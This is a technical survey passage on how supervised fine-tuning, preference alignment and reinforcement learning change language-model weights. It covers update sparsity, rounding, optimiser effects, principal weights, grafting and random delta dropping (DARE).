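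The same measure can show when a fine-tuned model is being compared with the wrong base checkpoint. Altaf found a similarity of 0.00 between the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B and the main released version of its base model. A checkpoint from the end of one mid-training run had a similarity of 0.995 to the SFT version, so Altaf used that as the base instead. SFT changed that checkpoint's weights by 9.8% of their size, while the DPO and reinforcement learning stages each changed the weights by less than 0.5%. Yet 61% of the weights differed after DPO and 48% after reinforcement learning, so counting changed weights alone would make these two stages look much more substantial than they were.

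The number of changed weights and the size of the change don't measure how much behaviour changes. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped. The first model preferred the better answer in 65% of new pairs and the second in 51%, which is close to guessing, but their updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank.

Altaf also replaced a real update with a random one. On GSM8K, the base Qwen3-0.6B scored 59.5% and the tuned model scored 64.5%. Adding random changes to the base model, with the same size as the real update in each matrix, reduced its score to between 4% and 6%.

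## Why do different kinds of training change different weights?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why RLVR and preference alignment usually leave more stored weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does. The first is that a model needs to change very little to learn from text it could have written itself. The second, developed for RLVR, is that each training step is small and the structure of the pretrained weights directs it away from the most influential weights. The third, for DPO, is that the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers partly cancel. Adam, the usual optimiser, poses a problem for all three explanations because it takes steps of roughly the same size whether gradients are large or small.

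### Learning from the model's own text

Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is how closely the training text resembles what the model already produces. Suppose a model answers a sum with "4" 80% of the time and "5" 20% of the time, and let $z$ be the difference between its scores for the two answers. Training on "4" pushes $z$ up by an amount proportional to 0.2, the probability the model had not yet given to that answer. Training on "5" pushes it down by 0.8. Averaged over the model's own answers, the push is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$. The same holds for any model:

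$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

When a model trains on its own unfiltered answers, the pushes therefore average to zero. If a program discards the wrong answers, each remaining "4" gives a push of 0.2. An answer from a dataset written by someone else gives a push of 0.99 if the model gave it a probability of 1%.

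The most informative evidence comes from runs that don't pair method and data in the usual way. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left most of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers changed nearly all of them, as described earlier. The data predicted how many weights changed better than the loss function did, although the runs also differed in other ways.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether common restraints on training were responsible for leaving so many weights unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference to the unchanged share, and SimPO, which has no reference model, still left 86.5% of a Llama 3 model's weights unchanged. They concluded that gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose total length exceeds a limit, wasn't responsible either, but the figures they give are for the KL penalty. A preliminary round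 of SFT isn't necessary for the effect, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped it.

Most weights can stay the same at each step even when the model trains on answers from an older version of itself. In one experiment by Miahi and Belilovsky, the model wrote new answers only every 32 steps, so it sometimes trained on text from a version 31 steps old. At least 98.5% of the bfloat16 weights still stayed the same at each step. The learning rate was so low, though, that the older version would have been nearly the same model.

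In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the data and the loss more cleanly. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with several losses, including SFT and GRPO, using the same answers from a stronger model. They also ran GRPO in the usual way, on answers the model wrote during training. The update from GRPO on the stronger model's answers had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 to the SFT update. When GRPO used the model's own answers, the similarity was only 0.025, and the update was about a tenth of the size.

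The run on the model's own answers also used a lower learning rate and fewer steps. The learning rate probably explains only part of the difference in update size, because raising it tenfold in the SFT runs roughly tripled the size of the update. The model may also have had little left to learn. It scored 94.0% on GSM8K before training and 93.7% after training on its own answers, whereas SFT reduced its score to 87.6%. Every LoRA update is dense, so the experiment can measure the size and direction of the change but not how many weights would have stayed the same in full training.

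### A small step in a structured network

Zhu and colleagues have a more detailed account of RLVR, which they call the Three-Gate Theory. Its first part is that each step keeps the model close to its current behaviour. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely among those the model already gives. The ideal result of such a step would be the distribution

$$\tilde q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;q(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

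where $q$ is the reference model's distribution, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how far the reward may shift the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for small steps, fitting the model to this target moves it by no more than about the KL divergence between the target and the current model.

Zhu and colleagues argue that updates are still restrained without an explicit KL penalty. Algorithms such as GRPO and DAPO (a variant without the penalty) use *ratio clipping*, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. When Zhu and colleagues ran DAPO, the divergence from the starting model grew steadily but not uncontrollably. Mukherjee and colleagues' control is therefore compatible with this part of the theory, because removing the KL penalty leaves ratio clipping in place.

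The second part concerns where a small step goes. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information. In the two-weight example used earlier to compare importance scores, the Fisher values were 0.01 and 100. If the divergence may not exceed 0.005, the first weight can move by 1 but the second by only 0.01. Zhu and colleagues infer that RLVR favours directions in which the model is insensitive, and that it leaves the main structure of each matrix intact.

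This inference is the weakest step in the argument. The limit on divergence restricts how far the weights can move in each direction, but the gradient and the optimiser determine where they do move. In the same example, the gradient is 100 times as large for the sensitive weight as for the insensitive one, so plain gradient descent would mostly change the sensitive weight, while Adam would move both by about the same amount.

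The theory also uses standard results about how a small change affects a matrix's singular values and directions. If $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the $k$-th singular value and the next, then

$$\sin\Theta_k\le\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\gamma_k},\qquad |s_k(W+\Delta W)-s_k(W)|\le\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2,$$

where $\Theta_k$ is the largest angle through which the space of the top $k$ directions turns and $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value of the change. With a gap of 2 and a change of size 0.1, the top directions turn by at most about 3 degrees.

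The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR hardly changed the top singular values and directions, while SFT changed them considerably more. One comparison used SFT and RLVR versions of Qwen3-14B that performed similarly in mathematics. However, the bounds apply to any small update, so RLVR could preserve a matrix's structure simply because it changes the weights less, even if nothing steers its updates.

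The third part of the theory is that bfloat16 rounding hides the smallest changes, so updates that affect some weights more than others look sparse.

### Principal weights under reinforcement learning

Measuring curvature directly would take too much computation for models that write long answers, so Zhu and colleagues use *principal weights* as a substitute. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*. To find the principal weights of a matrix, they rebuild it from its top singular directions and select the entries that are then largest. For example, the matrix

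$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&3&0\\3&3&0\\0&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

has singular values 6, 4 and 0. Rebuilding it from the top direction alone keeps the four 3s and turns the 4 into 0. The 3s are therefore the principal weights, although the 4 is the largest entry in the original matrix.

In RLVR models, Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights included fewer principal weights and more low-magnitude weights than expected by chance. Rounding could produce much of this pattern without any steering, because principal weights tend to be large and bfloat16 is more likely to round away an update of a given size when the weight is large. Miahi and Belilovsky calculated that, at a typical RLVR learning rate, about 95% to 98% of the weights in five models were too large for a typical single step to reliably change their stored values. The principal weights that did change often had small original values,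 which is also consistent with rounding.

Zhu and colleagues reply that small changes to a large weight would eventually show up if they kept going in the same direction, because the float32 copy accumulates them. This is fair, but it doesn't establish that the pretrained geometry is what stops them from adding up.

In a more direct test, Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with RLVR but updated only weights they had selected in advance. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

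| Weights they trained | Share of weights in linear layers | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.44% | 58.59% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.82% | 55.44% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.40% | 56.90% |
| Low-magnitude | 58.59% | 56.69% | 57.77% |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74.02% | 56.24% | 58.37% |
| Random | 74.02% | 55.34% | 56.89% |

Training only the principal half of the weights gave the lowest average in both measurements, though it was only about 1.5 points below training the other half. The model's behaviour also moved away from its starting point more slowly. Training a random 74% of the weights did no better than training the non-principal 50%, so the number of weights trained cannot explain the ranking.

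The model that trained only the principal weights was also still improving. It gained 1.62 points between steps 320 and 500, compared with 1.15 for full training. This looks more like slow learning than a barrier to learning. Rounding could again contribute, because the model runs on bfloat16 copies of its weights, and small updates to large weights take longer to change those copies. Repeating the principal-weight run with a higher learning rate would help to distinguish slow learning from a barrier.

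Zhu and colleagues tried higher learning rates with PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from a matrix's top singular directions. PiSSA had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in RLVR across several ranks and learning rates, and at higher rates its training often collapsed earlier. The collapse is better evidence that large changes along the principal directions are risky, because slow learning would not cause it.

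### Principal weights under supervised training

Liu and colleagues found that principal weights are both sensitive and useful to train. They added random noise of the same scale to weights chosen by different criteria in LLaMA-2-7B. Noise in the principal weights greatly raised perplexity, and the model stopped completing "Madrid is located in the country of" with "Spain". In a version fine-tuned on arithmetic, it reduced accuracy to zero. Noise in weights chosen by other criteria had little effect.

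The training method *LIFT* updates only the top 5% of principal weights and periodically recalculates which weights these are. In supervised training on arithmetic, it achieved a higher average score than full fine-tuning in all four Llama models tested. For Llama-3-8B, LIFT scored 81.78% and full fine-tuning scored 80.18%. LIFT also did better in both models trained on commonsense questions. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, with three models and four random seeds, training principal weights worked better than training weights selected by magnitude, by gradient or at random.

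Some of these margins are small. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, LIFT beat full fine-tuning by four questions in one Qwen model and three in another. Liu and colleagues also tried several ranks for LIFT and reported the best, whereas full fine-tuning has no rank to adjust. Still, matching full fine-tuning by training 5% of the weights is notable. It also shows that sensitive weights can be good ones to train, unlike the much smaller sets of large weights that ruined OLMo in Subramanian and colleagues' experiments.

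Principal weights were the best choice in LIFT's supervised training and the worst in Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement learning. But the experiments differed in more than the type of training. LIFT uses a small set of weights that changes over time, while Zhu and colleagues chose a fixed half of the weights in advance. Liu and colleagues left combining LIFT with reinforcement learning for future work. Training one model both ways on the same sets of weights would be a much fairer comparison.

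Zhu and colleagues say that SFT targets principal weights. LIFT doesn't show this, because it restricts changes to those weights. Ordinary SFT changes nearly every stored weight, so a map of which weights changed can't reveal much about whether it targets the principal ones. The size of each change would be more informative.

### How far do separate runs change the same weights?

If the pretrained model determines which weights training changes, separate runs from the same starting point should change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by varying the random seed, then the data, and finally the seed, data and algorithm together.

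| Runs compared | Changed in run 1 and also in run 2 | Expected by chance | Changed in run 2 and also in run 1 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with two seeds | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| DPO with two datasets | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| DPO and PRIME, with different seeds and data | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The two figures for a pair of runs can differ a lot because one run may change many more weights than the other. In every comparison, the overlap was at least 1.6 times the level expected by chance.

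Zhu and colleagues compared five public RLVR models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they measured the *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of weights that changed in both training runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. In the query matrix of one layer, the average overlap was 0.580, compared with 0.430 expected by chance. The other matrices in the layer gave similar results. If each run changed 60% of the weights, then about 73% of the weights that changed in one run would also have changed in another, compared with 60% by chance.

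Both baselines assume that every weight is equally likely to change, which rounding makes false. Imagine that half the weights are small and have a 90% chance of visibly changing in any run, while the other half are large and have a 30% chance. Each run changes 60% of the weights. Two runs that are otherwise unrelated would both change 45% of them, since

$$\tfrac12(0.9^2)+\tfrac12(0.3^2)=0.45,\qquad J=\frac{0.45}{0.6+0.6-0.45}=0.60.$$

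This overlap is slightly larger than the one Zhu and colleagues measured, and it occurs without any steering. The percentages are invented, but they show why a better baseline would compare weights of similar size. The changed weights also formed stripes along particular rows and columns. Dividing weights into small and large wouldn't predict these stripes unless weight sizes also varied by row and column.

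### The rotation experiment

Zhu and colleagues tried to test the role of the pretrained weights by rewriting two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what they compute. They multiplied the value and output matrices of an attention block by a rotation $R$, which cancels out:

$$A X W_V R\,(W_O R)^\top=A X W_V R R^\top W_O^\top=A X W_V W_O^\top.$$

$X$ contains the inputs, and $A$ contains the attention weights with which the head combines information from different positions in the input. The intervention in layer 25 was only a rotation, while the one in layer 20 also shuffled the order of the heads. The altered model was then trained with RLVR, and the positions of the weights that changed were compared with those from an ordinary run.

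The overlap fell to chance level in the rewritten layers but remained high in the untouched ones. Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry is the source of the bias. It does show that where the weights change depends on how the starting weights are arranged, not just on the task or what the layer computes.

But the experiment can't separate the effects of steering and rounding. A rotation mixes the entries of a matrix, which changes the locations of the small weights that register updates most easily. Shuffling the heads also moves their weights, so even identical changes to the same heads would appear in different places unless the researchers reversed the shuffle before comparing.

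The rotation also leaves every singular value unchanged and turns the associated directions with the rest of the matrix, so a rule that avoided principal directions could work just as well afterwards. The experiment instead disrupts the link between those directions and individual stored numbers. Comparing the updates after undoing the rotation would show whether training had made the same underlying change in different coordinates.

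### Cancelling gradients in DPO

DPO trains on two answers to one prompt, which leads to a different explanation. Write $m=\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]$, so that the DPO loss given earlier is $\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(m)$ for each pair. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities disappear when we differentiate:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

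The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Suppose the preferred answer is "The capital of France is Paris" and the rejected one is "The capital of France is Lyon". The first five words have the same context in both answers, so their gradients cancel exactly when the rejected answer's gradient is subtracted from the preferred answer's. Only the last word contributes. If two answers diverge and later use the same word, its contexts differ, so its gradients cancel only partly. SFT trains only on the preferred answer, so there is no second gradient to subtract.

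Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, built a theory on this cancellation and measured it in five models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) to Gemma-2-9B (9 billion). They computed gradients on 1,000 preference pairs before training. In a representative DPO gradient, 90.9% to 94.8% of the entries were near zero, compared with 3.9% to 19.7% for SFT.

It is less clear how much of the difference comes from cancellation. Sasaki and Sato don't specify how small a gradient entry must be to count as near zero. Unlike their SFT gradient, their DPO gradient includes the factor $\beta$, which is often about 0.1. If they applied the same fixed cut-off to both, this factor alone would move some DPO entries below it. Cancelling the shared tokens also doesn't make the remaining gradient sparse, since a single differing token can affect weights throughout the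 network.

Sasaki and Sato assume that each pair's gradient is sparse, and then show that a limited number of pairs determine the direction of the update. Each pair is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, so the difficult pairs come to dominate. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top 10% of pairs accounted for 12% of the total weighting after one pass through the data and 52% after three.

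The result is a sparse combination of sparse gradients, but it need not be very sparse itself. For GPT-2 Small, Sasaki and Sato's bound allows up to 14 decisive pairs out of 100. In their gradient measurement, 8.7% of the weights had gradients that were not near zero. If each decisive pair affected a different set of weights of that size, together the pairs could affect every weight in the model.

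Earlier results also suggest that cancellation isn't enough to keep most weights unchanged. DPO always subtracts one gradient from another, yet it changed nearly all the weights when the answers were unfamiliar. Cancellation doesn't seem necessary either, since KTO, a preference method that trains on answers rated one at a time, left between 81% and 96% of the weights unchanged in their two examples. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that cancellation may weaken or vanish when the two answers share no tokens.

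### What Adam does to small gradients

Sasaki and Sato's theory assumes plain gradient descent, in which a small gradient produces a small update. Adam instead changes each weight by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. If one weight has a constant gradient of 0.01 and another has a constant gradient of 0.00001, both move by almost exactly $\eta$ per step. Making a gradient 1,000 times smaller barely affects the update unless the gradient becomes comparable to $\varepsilon$, typically 0.00000001.

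Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, tested the effect of this rescaling in RLVR by training Qwen3 models on mathematics with four optimisers. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses neither running average, and the other three use one or both.

| Optimiser | Averages past gradients? | Rescales each weight's update? | Unchanged in Qwen3-1.7B | Unchanged in Qwen3-8B |
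|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | No | No | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | No | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 86.43% | 86.47% |
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 91.09% | 91.30% |

Rescaling accounts for the difference in how many weights change. AdamW changed more than 100 times as many weights as SGD, although the two usually produced similar accuracy. Qwen3-8B, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, averaged 70.0% with SGD and 69.5% with AdamW. SGD also changed far fewer weights than AdamW with PPO, in training on code and in a longer run on synthetic puzzles.

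SGD needed a much higher learning rate, so the optimiser wasn't the only setting that changed. The comparison also used the tolerance of 0.00001 discussed earlier, which may miss changes in small weights. Neither problem seems likely to explain such a large gap, and the matching results for RMSProp and AdamW point to the same cause.

The objection to gradient-size explanations is therefore largely right, because Adam turns many small gradients into visible changes. But by this measure, about 91% of the weights were unchanged even with AdamW, so something else must keep many updates from accumulating. One possibility is that the gradients keep changing sign.

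In the same paper, Mukherjee and colleagues compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The two pointed in almost the same direction in SFT (cosine similarity 0.997) but were nearly orthogonal in RLVR (−0.007).

Under Adam, a weight moves much further if its gradient keeps the same sign. Over 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight whose gradient never changes sign moves by about 0.0012. If the sign is random at each step, the weight typically moves only $\sqrt{400}=20$ steps' worth, or 0.00006. For a weight near 0.02, the first change registers easily in bfloat16, while the second is close to the smallest that registers.

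Training on the model's own text could therefore produce sparse changes because its gradients point in inconsistent directions, even if their size hardly matters. Unfiltered answers push the weights in directions that average out to zero, leaving a fairly weak signal from the rewards and a lot of noise. SFT on unfamiliar text keeps pushing the weights in the same direction until the model has learned it. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly, but it would reconcile the importance of the data with the way Adam works.

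The effect of cancellation in DPO might persist under Adam for a similar reason. If cancellation removes the part of the gradient that is consistent across batches and leaves the part that varies, Adam's steps will partly undo one another. Sasaki and Sato measured gradients only before training, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### From RLVR to preference alignment

The rotation experiment, the training restricted to principal weights, the comparison of five runs and the comparison of optimisers all used reinforcement learning with automatic checks, so their results may not extend to preference alignment. The evidence on overlap is broader because Mukherjee and colleagues' 2025 comparisons included several DPO runs.

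Zhu and colleagues also examined two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on preferences, one with DPO and one with SimPO. As in RLVR, the top singular values and directions hardly changed, and the changed weights tended not to be principal ones. The pattern therefore extends beyond RLVR, which raises a problem for the theory. Its argument for small steps assumes that the model learns from its current answers, but DPO and SimPO normally use a fixed set of preference pairs. Either something specific to these methods keeps their steps small, or the pattern comes from something they share with RLVR, such as a low learning rate combined with rounding.

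Nikolich and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that DPO changes weights differently from SFT even when both use answers from the same stronger model. The DPO update had a cosine similarity of about 0.06 to the SFT update and was 13 times smaller. But DPO also had a learning rate ten times lower and about 40 times fewer training examples. A tenfold change in learning rate alone reduced the similarity between two SFT updates to about 0.55, so the settings probably explain some of the difference in direction, but not all of it.

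A more direct test of the cancellation explanation would be to run DPO with SGD twice, once on pairs that share many tokens and once on pairs that share few. SGD makes small updates where gradients are small, so if cancellation is the cause, the run on pairs that share many tokens should change far fewer weights.

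## Are the weights that change the ones that carry the new behaviour?

Taken together, the changed weights always carry the new behaviour, because adding all the changes (the delta) to the base model produces the tuned model. It is harder to tell how much of the delta the behaviour needs and whether the largest changes matter most. Some researchers have tested this by adding only part of the delta to the base model. Others have compared the components that changed most with the components a task depends on. In some deltas the largest changes matter most, while in others a random selection of changes works as well or better.

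### Grafting a few weights

*Grafting* copies a chosen subset of fine-tuned weights into the base model and leaves the rest at their base values. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced it in this form:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\mathrm{base}}=\theta_{\mathrm{base}}+\gamma\odot\Delta\theta.$$

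The mask $\gamma$ has a 1 for each weight that takes its tuned value and a 0 for each weight that keeps its base value, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the toy refusal model used earlier, the weights $(a,b,c)$ are $(2,0,1)$ before tuning and $(2,3,6)$ after. The mask $(0,1,0)$ gives $(2,3,1)$, and the model refuses harmful requests in English. The mask $(0,0,1)$, which selects only the largest change, gives $(2,0,6)$, and the model complies with those requests. Weight Patching also mixes base and tuned weights, but it does this for one head or neuron at a time and measures an internal signal instead of the final behaviour.

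A real model has too many possible masks to try each one. Panigrahi and colleagues started from a mask that selected the weights that had changed most, let its values vary between 0 and 1, and adjusted them by gradient descent to reduce the loss on the task. They stopped after 100 steps, which kept the mask close to its starting point.

They tested this on RoBERTa-base, an early transformer, which they fine-tuned separately on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence implies another. Grafting at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of the tuned model's score on all 12 tasks with reported results for the larger training set. The average score fell from 92% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on two-sentence tasks. GPT-2 needed 0.05% of its weights.

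The 95% figure slightly overstates how much performance is preserved, because guessing gets half the answers right on tests with two options. On QNLI, which has two options, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%, preserving 91% of the tuned model's margin over guessing.

When the mask had to be very small, choosing weights only by how much they had changed worked much worse than learning the mask. The two methods still chose many of the same weights, so the size of the change was a useful starting point for the search. The search used labelled examples of the task, which makes it partly a form of training. The result shows that a tiny set of changes can be sufficient, but it does not rule out other such sets.

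Most of the delta seems to have made the model more confident without making it much more accurate. Grafted models were better *calibrated*, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On QNLI, the average gap between the two was 10.2 percentage points in the tuned model and 1.0 in the grafted one.

The grafted weights also depend on the base weights around them. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero instead of to their base values, even keeping 90% of the tuned weights did not preserve the skill.

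These results come from models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When the researchers used AdamW, they found no small graft that performed well unless they also penalised the total size of the changes during training. This fits the finding that Adam spreads changes over far more weights. The 0.01% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of fine-tuned language models.

### Dropping most of the delta at random

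Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, tried something that sounds much less promising. Their method, *DARE* (drop and rescale), deletes a random share $p$ of the entries in the delta and enlarges the rest to compensate:

$$\widehat\Delta_i=\frac{m_i\,\Delta_i}{1-p},\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{with probability }1-p\\0&\text{with probability }p.\end{cases}$$

With $p=0.9$, DARE keeps about one change in ten and makes it ten times as large. Yu, Yu and colleagues applied DARE to models fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics and code. They could often drop 90% of the changes with little loss in performance, and as much as 99% in a model with 70 billion weights.

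DARE works because a layer adds up many contributions. If $\Delta w_j$ is the change to a weight and $x_j$ its input, the layer's output changes by $\sum_j c_j$, where $c_j=\Delta w_jx_j$. Dropping and rescaling leave the average value of this sum unchanged, but add noise with variance

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2.$$

Suppose 1,000 weight changes each add 0.001 to an output, for a total of 1. After DARE drops 90% of them at random and multiplies the rest by 10, the total is still 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If ten changes of 0.1 made up the same total, the standard deviation would be 0.95, and there would be a 35% chance that DARE dropped all ten.

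When a model keeps its new behaviour after 90% of its weight changes are dropped at random, that behaviour must come from many small contributions, none of which is necessary by itself. Many different subsets of the changes are then sufficient, as long as the remaining changes are enlarged to roughly restore the original total effect. The dropped changes did contribute to the behaviour. Without the enlargement, Yu, Yu and colleagues found that dropping just 30% or 40% of the changes noticeably reduced performance.

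Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DARE the Extreme*, traced DARE's limits to the rescaling factor and to the size and spread of the contributions $c_j$. MetaMath-7B scored 65.5% on GSM8K with its full delta and 58.2% after DARE dropped 95% of it. When DARE dropped 99%, the score fell to zero, because multiplying the remaining changes by 100 also multiplies the noise. A smaller factor raised the score to 34.9%.

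How much of the delta a model can lose also depends on the behaviour. In *IMPART*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) removed about 97% of the delta from three models with 13 billion weights, using three methods. The first was DARE, and the second was a *low-rank* method that kept only the strongest singular directions of each delta matrix. The third, their own IMPART, discards the weakest directions and then randomly deletes entries from the others, deleting fewer from the strongest.

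| Test | Base model | Full delta | DARE | Low-rank | IMPART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 17.80 | 63.96 | 58.91 | 56.25 | 60.20 |
| HumanEval (code) | 32.32 | 59.76 | 54.27 | 57.32 | 59.76 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 19.04 | 33.64 | 24.77 | 26.06 | 26.80 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 0.71 | 18.39 | 2.27 | 8.45 | 9.88 |

DARE preserved 89% of the improvement over the base model in mathematics and 80% in code, but only 39% on IFEval and 9% on AlpacaEval. The last two tests used Llama-2-Chat, which had also been trained with RLHF, so the difference may come from that training as well as the task. Yang and colleagues found that random dropping made the Llama 2 chat models repeat themselves.

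Both methods that favour strong directions did much better than DARE on AlpacaEval. When Yang and colleagues made IMPART delete entries equally from strong and weak directions, its score on GSM8K fell to zero. A direction's strength can therefore matter a lot even when no single entry is essential. Ranking the changes one by one would miss a direction that is strong because thousands of small changes line up.

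DARE may also work less well on newer models. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports that randomly dropping 50% of the delta, with rescaling, almost completely destroyed the language ability of instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Their larger deltas are one likely reason. *D-QRELO* (2026) found average changes of 0.002 to 0.004 per weight in the models it studied, whereas changes were mostly below 0.0008 in the models used to test earlier methods. It also found that more fine-tuning data led to larger changes. DARE had already failed in Yu, Yu and colleagues' own tests on models with long additional pretraining, whose weights changed by up to about 0.03.

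### Changed layers and important components

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the parts of a model that changed most in fine-tuning with the parts a task depends on, in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions and translating English into French.

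They ran the base and tuned models on the same text and compared how each attention head divided its attention among earlier positions, averaging the KL divergence between the two models' attention patterns over the heads in each layer. They also measured how much each layer's representations had changed.

To measure importance, they used *edge attribution patching*, which scores the connections between components in the tuned model. An edge runs from the output of one component, $u$, to the input of a later one, $v$. The method compares a normal input $x$ with a corrupted input $x'$ that hides the information needed for the task. For example, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes the same phrase with "tedious" masked. The score of an edge is

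$$S_{u\to v}=\left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\langle\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{M}(x),\;a_v(x)-a_v(x')\big\rangle\right|.$$

Here $a_v(x)$ is the normal input to $v$, $a_v(x')$ is its input when $u$'s contribution comes from the corrupted text, and $\mathcal M$ is the margin, the correct answer's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The formula estimates how much corrupting the edge would reduce the margin. Like SNIP, it is a first-order approximation, so it can be inaccurate for large interventions.

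Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task. They chose this cut-off because a model using only those edges, with every other contribution set to zero, retained at least 90% of its performance. They also tested the edges by replacing their contributions with those from the corrupted text, which reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges.

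Corrupting random edges did a surprising amount of damage. Even GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the four models, has tens of thousands of edges, so a random 400 should include only a few of the top 400. If the top 400 are nearly sufficient on their own, corrupting other edges should matter much less. Corrupted edges may add wrong information, while zeroed edges only leave information out. Whatever the reason, the top edges matter more than average, but the model also depends on others.

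The important edges were concentrated in a few layers. Li and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 if importance is spread evenly over all the layers and 0 if it is all in one. The values ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. For comparison, an even spread over four of 16 layers would give 0.5. Changes in attention were spread more evenly, and the layers where attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges. Representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

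However, the study measured changes in attention and representations, not weights. A late layer can behave very differently after tuning because its inputs changed, even if its own weights didn't. A test of the weights would compare each layer's importance with how much its weights changed.

Edge attribution also identifies everything the tuned model uses for a task, including components inherited unchanged from the base model. In the toy refusal model, it would find the weight $a$, which refusal depends on but training never altered. We should therefore expect some mismatch between the components that change and those that matter if fine-tuning builds on existing components, as Prakash and colleagues found with object tracking. The largest model tested had seven billion weights, so the result may not hold for much bigger ones.

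Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on a different kind of task, and that the harm tended to be greater when more of the same components were important to both tasks. They then froze these shared components and trained the rest of the model on the first task. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved performance on the second task in all nine combinations of model and tasks, by between 2% and 84%.

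This is evidence that changes to a model's important components affect its behaviour, even if other components change more. But freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, and a model that learns less of the first task may also forget less of the second. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen components would show how much of the benefit comes from protecting the shared ones.

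### Final layers change most, but middle layers train best

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did measure weights, although only those in the attention blocks. They fine-tuned models on a separate dataset and calculated the total change in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices:

$$\Delta\mathcal W^{(l)}=\sqrt{\sum_{W\in\{Q,K,V,O\}}\lVert W^{(l)}_{\mathrm{tuned}}-W^{(l)}_{\mathrm{base}}\rVert_F^2}.$$

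The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In OLMo 2 13B, the change grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. Leaving out the MLP blocks is a significant gap because they contain most of a layer's weights.

The representations followed a similar pattern in the released base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models. In OLMo 2 32B, the similarity score between the two versions (1 means the geometry is unchanged) stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94. Zhao and colleagues describe the layers between 20% and 80% of the model's depth as stable and the final ones as highly sensitive.

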